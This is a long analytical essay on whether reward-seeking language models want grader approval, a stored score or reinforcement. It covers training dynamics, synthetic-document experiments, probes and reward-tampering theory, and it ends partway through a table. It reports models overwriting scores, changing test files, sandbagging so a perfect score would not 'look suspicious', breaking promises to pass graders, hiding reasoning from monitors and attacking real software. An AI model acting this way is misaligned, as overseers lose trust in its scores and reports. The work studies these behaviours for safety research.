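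The assumption about planning is plausible for capable models, but finding out where reward comes from helps only a model that wants "whatever my reward really is". A model that already wants the grader's approval has no need to test whether its reward comes from somewhere else. Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't plan the way the paper assumes, though he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that do.

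Language models fit the assumption about plausibility better than many other systems. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates chess and rewards me when it records a win", so Cohen expects a chess program never to consider the second idea. An agent that needs to model computers anyway can represent the second idea with little added complexity, and a language model is trained on a lot of text about graders and databases.

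The assumption that the agent loses little by testing fits worst. For the median task, the equivalent of holding up the paper would be submitting a program that overwrites the stored score. The model wouldn't find out what happened, because the attempt ends there and the next one begins with no memory of it. Cohen adds that testing is less worthwhile for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, since each test takes up a larger share of the time it cares about. That would apply to a model that wants reward only for the current episode.

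The other two assumptions are about what the model can do rather than what it wants. A model that writes functions inside a sealed container has few ways to control its reward, while one with internet access has many more.

The argument therefore doesn't apply directly to language models. But part of it still holds, because the training software responds to the stored score much as the agent responds to the camera. If a program overwrites its score, the software receives the result of that "experiment" and changes the model accordingly, even though the model is never shown the result.

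### Ten thousand episodes

Suppose a model goes through 10,000 training episodes. In 9,900 of them, the grader's verdict and the stored score agree, and the model does the task successfully. In the other 100, it has to choose between two programs:

- The grader will approve the first program, but its stored score will be 0.
- The grader will reject the second program, but it will overwrite its score with a 1.

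A model that knows all this collects 9,900 rewards if it follows approval and 10,000 if it follows the number. If approval and the number never conflicted, it would collect 10,000 either way, and the data would favour neither desire.

With N episodes and C conflicts, the difference is:

rewards for following the number − rewards for following approval = N − (N − C) = C

C can't be negative, so no number of such episodes will favour approval. They can push a model from approval towards the number, but not back again. (Random recording faults don't have this effect, since they reward both desires equally.)

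The same thing happens later in the reward process. When one answer would get a higher score and another would get stronger reinforcement, as in the survey experiment, training favours the one that gets stronger reinforcement. In general, when two steps of the process favour different answers, training reinforces the answer favoured by the later step.

A developer might try to reverse this with audits. Suppose an auditor looks at the conflicts before the weights change and corrects some of the scores to match the grader's verdict. The table shows how many rewards reach the training software:

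| What the model follows | No conflicts | 100 conflicts, no audit | Auditor corrects all 100 | Auditor corrects 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | 10,000 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 9,980 |
| The score as first recorded | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,920 |
| The score after any audit | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Audits reduce the reward of a model that wants the first recorded score, but not of one that wants the final score. The last entry assumes that the model can predict which 80 scores the auditor will correct. If it knows only that each correction is 80% likely, it does best by always choosing the approved program, and it collects 9,980 rewards, the same as a model that follows approval. An audit, like the button beside the magic box, only changes what the score tracks, so unpredictable audits can remove the advantage of wanting the final score but can't turn it into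 a disadvantage.

Automated monitors raise the same problem. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect.

Apollo Research, which studied reward-seeking in o3, similarly argues that developers cannot reward a model for not trying to get a high reward, because appearing indifferent to its score would then become another way to score well. It adds that whenever a model correctly sees a conflict between what gets rewarded and what its developers intended, training reinforces putting reward first. Apollo compares reward with the intended task, whereas the comparison in the 10,000 episodes is between two parts of the reward process, but the difficulty in both cases is that the score determines what training reinforces.

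Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by controlling which weights each update changes. Hu and colleagues confine the updates from detected hacks to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this could also prevent hacks that the monitor had missed, though they used only small models and simple monitors. In the median task, training would still reinforce a program that overwrote its score, but if the monitor caught the program, the developer could later remove most of what the model had learned from it.

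### How much difference a hundred conflicts make

The totals show which way training pushes, but not how far. That depends partly on how often the model already acts on each desire. Suppose it follows the number in a conflict with probability p and follows approval otherwise. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each conflict changes the log-odds of following the number, ln(p / (1 − p)), by an average of:

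learning rate × p(1 − p)

The 9,900 other episodes make no difference on average, because both desires earn the same reward in them. With an invented learning rate of 0.1, the expected results are roughly:

| Chance of following the number at the start | After 100 conflicts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 87% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 0% | 0% |

The same training data can change one model far more than another. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's starting point affects how reinforcement learning changes it. Methods that divide by the spread of a group's rewards reinforce rare successes more strongly, but they can't reinforce behavior that never occurs. If a model would overwrite its score in only one conflict in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that it won't do so in any of the 100 conflicts.

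Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this in terms of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read from a model's outputs, the equation is:

change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. Suppose half of a model's programs overwrite their scores, and an update multiplies the probability of each of those programs by 1.1 and each of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so the share of programs that overwrite their scores rises from 50% to 55%. If no program overwrites its score, the covariance is zero.

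The equation covers any trait that occurs together with reinforcement, whether or not it causes the reinforcement. In Sober's terms, it measures selection *of* a trait, not selection *for* it. Soubki and colleagues use "hitchhiker" for a trait that spreads but that the reward doesn't target. A habit of seeking approval could spread this way when approval and high scores occur together, even though the software responds only to the scores.

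Their main experiment shows that a model may fail to learn what the reward tracks, even when conflicts are common. They trained a small language model on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a hint about the answer, and rewarded only correct answers. Each run used 1,600 questions, and the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run.

The researchers then tested the models with wrong hints. When the training hints had been right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the training hints had been right only 10% or 25% of the time, or when training had included no hints, the wrong hints had almost no effect.

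The 50% result is surprising because the models learned to follow hints even though, on about 800 questions, following the hint earned nothing and the correct answer earned a reward. A model that always calculated the right answer would have collected twice as many rewards. The small model probably wasn't good enough at arithmetic at the start, so following the hint was the best strategy it could readily use. The totals for the 10,000 episodes have the same limitation, because they compare two desires that the model can already act on competently.

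The order in which a model learns also matters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left, then to head for the top-left region while passing through the cheese if possible, and only later to go straight to the cheese. If training had ended during the second stage, the agent would have kept a simpler goal than the one its rewards favoured.

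A language model might similarly learn to seek approval before it discovers that it can overwrite scores. Seeking approval would already succeed in the 99% of episodes where approval and the score agree. Group-relative training produces no update when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, so these episodes would eventually do little to strengthen any other desire. Only the episodes where the two conflict would still favour wanting the score itself, and they would have no effect until the model tried overwriting it.

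### Several goals can fit the same data

Suppose the model does learn to collect all 10,000 rewards. It may want a high number, or it may want approval and have picked up a separate habit of overwriting one particular file. If that file was available in all 100 conflicts, both kinds of model would collect every reward. They would behave differently if the developer moved the scores to a database, because only the model that wants a high number would look for them there.

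Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct. The CoinRun agent that ran to the right instead of to the coin is an example. In their framework, the problem can arise when two settings of a model's weights both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on chance and on the learning system's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

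Their definition concerns behaviour and doesn't require the model to represent a goal, but the approval and stored-number readings raise the same problem.

One of their examples shows that useful information in the data may not be enough. An agent in a simple grid earned +1 for each apple it collected and −1 whenever a monster hit it. It could also collect shields, which earned no reward but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples.

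In training, apples earned rewards and shields never did, so the data was enough to identify the right goal. But an agent that preferred shields to apples still did well as long as there were monsters. Another agent, trained on episodes of 100 steps, encountered situations without monsters and learned to collect apples in them.

More varied training therefore helps if it includes situations in which the candidate goals lead to different actions. A mixture of coding, essays and mathematics doesn't separate the three readings of reward-seeking in this way, and may instead make all three more likely. In the mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start. The less likely it was, the more variety is needed, and the threshold is roughly a straight line when the two are plotted on logarithmic scales.

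Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. But seeking approval would also work across many environments, so this prediction doesn't support one reading over another.

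Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the Apollo experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The increase in reward-seeking that Apollo had found in o3 did not appear.

Simplicity may not break the tie between goals that fit the data, because what is simple for a model depends on the concepts it already has. A single desire for a high number looks simpler than a desire for approval plus a habit of overwriting a file. But a model that has read many stories about teachers and few descriptions of training software may learn "please the grader, and change this file when you can" more easily than a desire about a score in a buffer.

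Developers might therefore try to influence a model's goals by changing what it knows about grading. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that the results are hard to predict. Models often follow automated graders' criteria literally but pay more attention to what a person really wants. If a model knew less about automated graders, training might still reinforce its literal obedience, and the model might then obey people just as literally. Puria doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but the example shows how the same rewards could strengthen a different motive.

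A similar uncertainty affects inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw in the task is acceptable. They aim to reinforce obedience to instructions instead of a desire for reward. Puria points out that this training might still reinforce the desire for reward and teach the model to act on it only in certain settings.

### What the data can tell an observer

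The agent with the magic box uses its data as a scientist would, comparing hypotheses with what it has observed. A language model's training data, however, change the model whether or not anyone draws a conclusion from them. An observer can therefore learn a great deal from a conflict that changes the model very little.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a model follows the number in 95% of conflicts or follows approval in 95% of them. The observer then sees it follow the number three times in a row. The odds in favour of the number become:

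(0.95 / 0.05)³ = 6,859 to 1

With the learning rate used earlier, those three conflicts would raise the model's own tendency to follow the number only from 95% to about 95.1%.

Training can't favour wanting approval over wanting a high score, but a model can show an observer that it prefers approval by repeatedly giving up a high score to get it. The observer would need to know that the model had noticed it could overwrite its score, because a model that hadn't noticed would behave the same way whatever it wanted.

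Without any conflicts, the observer learns nothing about which reading is right:

odds after the data = odds before the data × 1

Training data can't settle which one the model wants, whether it covers 10,000 episodes or 10 billion. The model could still have a definite desire because of its inductive bias or the concepts it learned in pretraining.

If a desire's content depends on its history, as Millikan and Papineau hold, conflicts can also help make one reading true. If a model's desire for a high number won it 100 extra rewards, its history favours the stored-number reading, whereas a history without conflicts does not. A developer who creates conflicts to find out what a model wants may therefore change what it wants by training on the results. The developer can avoid this by recording the model's choice and leaving that episode out of the update.

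## Can experiments on the trained model settle which one it wants?

Most of a model's choices reveal very little about what it wants, even if an observer leaves them out of training. For example, a model that wants a good verdict and a model that wants to help the user will both write a working median function. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a way to tell the two apart. They changed what a model believed about its grader, then checked whether its code changed too.

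### What models write about graders

Reading the model's reasoning would be simpler, but it can miss actions aimed at the grader. On tasks designed to tempt reward-seekers, two versions of o3 without safety training wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without writing about graders.

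A model's written reasoning can also fit several motives. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution. The model wrote that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Giving up some of its score seems to count against the stored-number reading. But the model may have expected to lose the whole score or be retrained if someone investigated, or it may have cared what the investigators would think.

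### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues could have told the model in its prompt what the grader liked, but a capable model may not believe this or may think it is being tested. When a prompt gave graders and users conflicting preferences, GPT-5.5 concluded that it was being tested and wrote code in the users' preferred style. Another model chose the users' style because it expected graders to reward it.

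The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented documents that treat some claim as true. The documents included company memos, style guides and academic papers. They described what somebody preferred but never showed an AI acting on that preference, because the model might otherwise have copied the behaviour.

The preferences were about three harmless coding habits: whether to build a Python list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. The documents attributed preferences to four authorities: an automated OpenAI code grader, the users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law.

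At first, each model read about only one authority, which didn't reveal which authority it wanted to please. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU regulation favouring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions. The models changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The researchers call this problem belief transfer. It could affect a model that only wants to help users, since it might reasonably guess that users like whatever graders reward.

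The solution is to put two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy reads the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half of them about each authority. If the first copy writes comprehensions and the second writes loops, the model is following the grader, and a belief about what users want can't explain the difference.

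The researchers measure the difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is how often the first copy writes comprehensions, and R₂ is how often the second does. A positive gap favours the grader. Log-odds are useful because a habit that is already very common can't become many percentage points more common. A rise from 50% to 90% is 40 points, while a rise from 90% to 99% is only 9. But each multiplies the odds by about ten, so the gaps in log-odds are similar, at 2.2 and 2.4.

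A rate of 0% or 100% would make the log-odds infinite, so the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every count. If a copy writes comprehensions in 300 programs out of 300, they treat this as 301 out of 302, and the log-odds are 5.7.

### A check on models with known targets

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues made three models whose targets they knew. They started with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and told it to serve one authority in tasks where the authorities disagreed. They kept the attempts in which it complied, rewrote the reasoning to present serving that authority as the model's own wish, and trained the model on the result.

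On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. For example, the model trained to please graders wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when only the grader wanted them than when only users did.

The model trained to please users did worse, slightly favouring the grader over users on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing training had the weakest effect. They may be right, but a method biased towards graders would produce the same result. Such a bias would matter less when comparing versions of one model, since it should affect them all about equally.

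### What the experiment found

The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of one training run. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three habits, six pairs of authorities and two directions of disagreement. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's lead over each of the other authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) grew during training. The gaps between those three changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but weak or uncertain on a set of practice exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

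They then replaced the coding habits with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model needed an editing tool to finish, and its supervisor would grant access only if the model promised never to use the tool. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership held opposite views about whether finishing mattered more than honesty. The table shows how often the model made the promise and broke it.

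| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Reading that the grader rewarded finishing made little difference to the late version, which had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. The large change came from reading that the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they reminded it of honesty in general. The researchers found the same pattern when they tested whether the models would falsify a safety report.

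In one transcript, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership would treat any deception as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission that it couldn't do the task. It concluded that the tests would fail, made the promise, and broke it.

The method also detected the effects of training that rewards cheating. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, which the models learned to pass by changing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's choice between comprehensions and loops was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned changing test files, so a narrow habit of changing them wouldn't explain the increase.

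The o3 results come from a single training run. Finetuning on documents also produces a new model, which might differ from the original in more than its beliefs. A model that shows no gap may not be seeking reward, or it may not have thought of the documents while it worked. The results do appear fairly stable. In an earlier version of the method, the researchers trained five copies of a model on overlapping samples of documents, and the copies' rates differed by at most six points.

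### Three readings with the same prediction

The experiment separates the grader from users and developers, but it doesn't separate approval from the stored number or the update. In one invented script, graders take comprehensions as a sign of expertise, and programs that use them pass 96% of quality checks. According to the documents, the grader also scores programs during reinforcement learning. A model that believes this will expect a comprehension to bring approval, a high score and reinforcement.

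If the grader rewards finishing the task, breaking the promise earns a passing grade, which leads to a high score, which normally leads to reinforcement. All three readings therefore also predict the change from 9% to 87%.

The method assumes that the model has a concept of a grader that matches the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues call the grader (which assigns the model's reward), the user (who talks to the model) and the developer (who trains it) "natural abstractions", meaning concepts that any capable model has good reason to form. They expect more capable models to represent these roles more sharply, and take their results as some evidence that the concepts match.

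But the results show only that the grader is connected to something the model wants, which could be any of the three links. Suppose Ann, who wants money, learns that her manager gives raises to people who arrive early. She will start arriving early even if she doesn't care what the manager thinks. In the same way, a model that wanted a high stored score would respond to news about the grader, because it would expect the grader to determine the score.

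It also isn't clear what a model would count as a grader. The researchers count monitors, which may judge a model's work without storing a score or causing an update. If a model tried as hard to satisfy such a monitor as it did other graders, that would favour the approval reading. If it stopped trying once it learned that the verdict would never affect its weights, that would favour the update reading, or a version of the stored-number reading in which only scores used in training matter.

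The researchers acknowledge that large amounts of reinforcement learning might give models concepts that are hard to describe in ordinary text. A model might then respond to documents about graders without having any concept we would translate as "grader". Kimi may show a milder form of this mismatch, since the documents described OpenAI's grader and Kimi comes from another company. That could partly explain its small shift, although Redwood had the impression that Kimi had absorbed the reward-hacking training less thoroughly than gpt-oss-120b.

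### A proposal for separating all three

The same method could test the three readings if the documents described a training system in which approval, scores and updates favoured different programs. The design below is an untested proposal.

Python has three common ways of inserting a value into a piece of text: f-strings, the format method and the percent sign. In one version of the documents, the grader is a language model that prefers f-strings, but a fault in the conversion of its verdicts gives programs that use the format method the highest stored scores. The training software then subtracts the average score for the style from each program's score. Most programs that use the percent sign fail, so their average is low and a working one gets the strongest reinforcement. For a working program, the invented numbers might be:

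| Style | Grader's opinion | Stored score | Average for the style | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-string | Excellent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Format method | Poor | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Percent sign | Poor | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The three styles can be assigned to the three links in six ways, so the experiment needs six copies of the model, each with its own version of the documents. The researchers would ask every copy for ordinary programs and record which style it used. For each link, they would then average across the copies how often each one chose the style that its documents assigned to that link.

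This average removes the effect of the model's existing habits. Suppose the model ignores the documents and uses f-strings 90% of the time, the format method 8% and the percent sign 2%. Each link goes with each style in two of the six copies, so the average for every link is (90% + 8% + 2%) / 3, or about 33%. An average above that means the model favours that link.

| What the model is like | Chooses the approved style | Chooses the high-scoring style | Chooses the most reinforced style |
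|---|---|---|---|
| It wants approval | Near 100% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| It wants a high stored score | Near 0% | Near 100% | Near 0% |
| It wants reinforcement | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 100% |
| It doesn't act on these beliefs | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| It has no definite target | Depends on the wording or the copy | Depends on the wording or the copy | Depends on the wording or the copy |

The researchers could test the last possibility by varying the wording of the task. Some prompts would mention a reviewer, some a score, some a training run, and some none of these. If the model has a definite desire for a high score, it should choose the high-scoring style under every wording. If its choice changes with the wording, its dispositions don't favour any one link.

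The documents might also create the preference they are supposed to reveal. A model that had never distinguished approval from a stored score would have to do so after reading about a system in which they conflict. The researchers could check for this by training several sets of copies on different samples of the documents. If one set followed approval and another followed the score, the original model probably had no preference between them and acquired one from the documents. If every set followed the score, the original model probably already preferred it.

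Belief transfer would be a problem here too. A model that wanted to write good code might choose the approved style because a grader's opinion is better evidence of quality than a faulty score. The documents would therefore have to say that the three styles are equally good and that users and developers don't care which one the model uses. They would also have to say that the developers won't correct the scores, because otherwise a model that wanted a high final score might follow the grader's opinion.

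Before testing an ordinary model, the researchers should train three models, each to pursue a different one of the three links, and check that the method can tell them apart. Without that check, a result of 33% in every column might mean only that the documents were too confusing. A clear result would be strong evidence about the model's dispositions, though it wouldn't settle the question for someone who thinks only training history matters.

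### What researchers find inside the model

Researchers can also look for the desire inside the model. One common tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that takes the numbers inside the network at some stage of its calculation and produces a reading:

reading = w · h + b

Here h is the list of internal numbers. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the reading is high for examples with one label, such as "the model is thinking about a grader", and low for the others.

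Anthropic has checked several models for signs that they were aware of graders. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found such signs in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 represented tasks differently depending on whether they were easy or hard to cheat on. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders.

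A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Researchers can test for this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of internal activity while the model runs:

new h = h − αv

Here v is the pattern, and α sets how much of it to remove. When Anthropic steered Fable 5 away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, so the representation affects what the model does.

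But all three readings predict that result, because a model that thinks less about grading will get less approval, lower scores and less reinforcement. Even a model that only wanted to do the task well might score lower, because thinking about the grader could help it work out what the task requires.

Researchers call what the probe detects a "grader representation", but if their examples of grading all involve a verdict, a score and an update, the probe could be responding to any of the three. The same problem arose with the frog's cell, which responds to both flies and pellets. More examples of the same kind would make the probe more reliable but wouldn't show which of the three it detects.

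Researchers could better distinguish approval from score by writing stories in which a teacher praises an essay but enters a zero by mistake, and others in which the teacher dislikes the essay but enters full marks. If the reading is high whenever there is praise, whatever mark the teacher enters, the pattern looks more like a representation of approval than of a score.

Even then, philosophers would disagree about what it represents. On Neander's theory, it might represent the visible signs of praise. On Millikan's, it might represent a pass, if the model used it to get drafts past a grader. Shea's answer would depend on which correlation best explained the model's success. The probe supplies evidence needed to apply any of these theories, but interpreting that evidence requires choosing between them.

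A model can also represent approval without wanting it. To find out what the model wants, researchers could separately steer how much approval and how high a score it expects while it chooses between two programs. If raising the expected score for a program made the model choose it, and raising the expected approval did not, this would be good evidence for the stored-number reading. If the model has only one pattern for doing well, researchers won't be able to steer the two expectations separately, which would be some evidence that its desire is indeterminate.

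### Honest tests

Alex Mallen suggests a more direct experiment in his essay for Redwood Research. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and its training process inside an isolated container, then watch what it does. They are open about the situation, so the model will probably understand that misbehaving could stop them from deploying it.

A model that cares only about reward on the current episode should, in theory, set its reward to the maximum even if that prevents its deployment, but a model that wants influence after deployment has a reason to behave well and wait. Honest tests could therefore expose some reward-seekers but miss influence-seekers and schemers.

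The basic offer doesn't separate the three readings, because a model with full control can raise its score and reinforce itself at the same time. Developers could instead offer two controls, one that raises the stored score but prevents any update, and one that reinforces the model's last action but leaves the score unchanged. A model that wanted a high number should choose the first, unless it cares only about scores that training will use. A model that wanted reinforcement should choose the second. A model that wanted approval would have little reason to use either, unless it thought doing so would please the developers.

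The main difficulty is that the model may not trust the developers. It may expect them to interrupt it as soon as it does something they dislike, and then train it not to do so again. Mallen suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to believe such offers, but he isn't confident that either would work. If they trained the model against what it did in honest tests, it might learn that the offers are not honest. A model that leaves the controls alone may not want anything they provide, or may not believe that they work.

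### When the model recognises the test

Models now often suspect that someone is testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in new models. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

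*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese press account of the findings, reports that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less informative. The same account reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes among the models tested.

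Considering whether a situation is a test doesn't always change what a model does. Anthropic has tried to measure how often it does by having an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its audits. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the investigator connected awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say how the choices changed or by how much.

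A small experiment on a closely related model suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

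Experiments on reward-seeking are especially hard to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested, because a test has a grader too. Suppose researchers give a model a chance to overwrite its failing score, and it suspects that they are watching. It might leave the score alone to win their approval, to get a high mark on their test, or to avoid a training update that would discourage what it did. All three motives then predict the same good behaviour, even though the researchers designed the choice to tell them apart.

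Højmark and colleagues avoid part of this problem by putting the belief into the model's weights instead of its prompt. If both copies of the model suspect a test but still act on what they have learned about the grader, the difference between them is still informative. But if a model ignored the documents whenever it suspected a test, and suspected one in 96% of episodes, only the other 4% would reveal its preference. A model might also notice that someone had implanted the belief. The researchers found no clear case of this in their transcripts, but they aren't sure the method will work on more capable models.

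What a model writes about being tested isn't always a reliable guide either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same standard, a model that overwrites its score shouldn't escape suspicion just because it wrote that the database was probably fake.

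Good behaviour is harder to interpret, and so is any choice that the model thinks the researchers hope to see. The proposed three-way experiment is especially vulnerable to this problem. After reading thousands of documents about a training system whose grader, database and updates each favour a different text format, a capable model might well guess that someone wants to know which of the three it cares about.

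## What each answer implies about reward tampering

A reward-seeking model might get what it seeks without doing its task, by altering the process that rewards it. Which part of that process it has reason to alter depends on what it seeks. The best-known formal analysis of reward tampering assumes that the agent seeks a number, so it doesn't examine what else a model might seek.

### When tampering pays

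*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides reward tampering into two kinds. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly influences the program that calculates its reward, the program's output, or the feedback that trains the program. An agent tampers with the reward function's inputs if it leaves the program alone but distorts the information the program receives about the world.

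In the median function example, altering the test script or the score it returns would be the first kind of tampering. Giving the script a false report of the function's results would be the second. Writing a function that works only for the eight test lists is neither; Everitt and colleagues call it gaming, because the script correctly observes what the function does with those lists.

They work out when tampering pays by drawing diagrams of what can affect what. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In a diagram, this requires a path of arrows that runs from one of the agent's decisions, through the event, to the reward. There can be three kinds of path:

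- decision → state of the world → reward
- decision → reward function → reward
- decision → accuracy of what the function observes → reward

Designers want the agent to use only the first path. The other two make it possible, but not certain, that the agent would gain from tampering. If the reward function already gave every situation the highest possible reward, for example, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. But if either of those two paths is missing, the agent has no reason to tamper in the corresponding way, no matter how capable it is.

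Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area:

reward = D × number of diamonds + R × number of rocks

The designers want D to be 1 and R to be −1. At first the values are reversed, so the agent gets rewards for rocks, but visiting a user corrects them. The agent can also set the values itself. Suppose one diamond and two rocks are in the goal area. The reward is 1 − 2 = −1 with the intended values, and 1 + 2 = 3 if the agent has set both values to 1. An agent seeking as much reward as possible therefore sets both to 1 and collects everything.

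### Judging plans by the present reward function

One remedy is to change how the agent compares plans. At step k, an ordinary agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, while the modified agent adds up the rewards that its present function would give to the same future:

- Ordinary agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
- Modified agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, Θₜ is the reward function in use at that step, and Θₖ is the one in use now. A later change to the reward function can raise the first sum directly, but not the second. Similarly, a programmer who judges her work by today's tests gains nothing by replacing them tomorrow, because buggy code would still fail today's tests.

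The modified agent may still have an indirect reason to interfere. Its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has then, so if it takes this into account, it will try to keep its present one. In the grid, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues count preventing a correction as tampering too. They also describe a version that plans as though it would follow its present function forever. It neither avoids the user nor changes the values itself, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

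Even that result depends, among other things, on the reward function affecting the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

The remedy also leaves the inputs open to tampering. If the agent covers part of its camera lens with a picture of a diamond, the current reward function will count the picture as a diamond. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of the camera image. To predict its future observations well, an agent needs to keep track of where the real diamonds are, even when a picture blocks its view. But the reward function must decode those beliefs correctly, or the agent could gain reward from decoding errors.

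The first remedy worked in a small trial. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that an ordinary agent in a similar grid quickly learned to tamper and collected more reward. The modified agent left the reward function alone and was much better at collecting diamonds.

These results are about agents whose goals the designers have written down. Everitt and colleagues use "RL agent" for any agent that optimises a reward signal, and they set aside whether training would give a model that goal. Their ordinary agent fits the stored-number reading by definition. Their diagrams end at the reward and don't show the agent's weights changing afterwards, so they don't cover the update reading. The remedy would also be difficult to apply to a language model, because its developers don't write down the sum it uses to compare plans.

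The remedy does suggest two versions of the approval reading. A model might want the approval of the grader as it is now, or of whatever grader is in place when its work is marked. Only in the second case could the model get what it wants by altering the grader.

### Five opportunities

Suppose a model's median function has a bug, and the model has one of the five opportunities below. The other attempts fail unless the model's action changes their results. Each entry shows whether taking the opportunity would get the model what it wants.

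| What the model wants | Misleading the grader | Altering the grader | Overwriting a score that training won't use | Altering the update | Acting in deployment, where nothing is scored |
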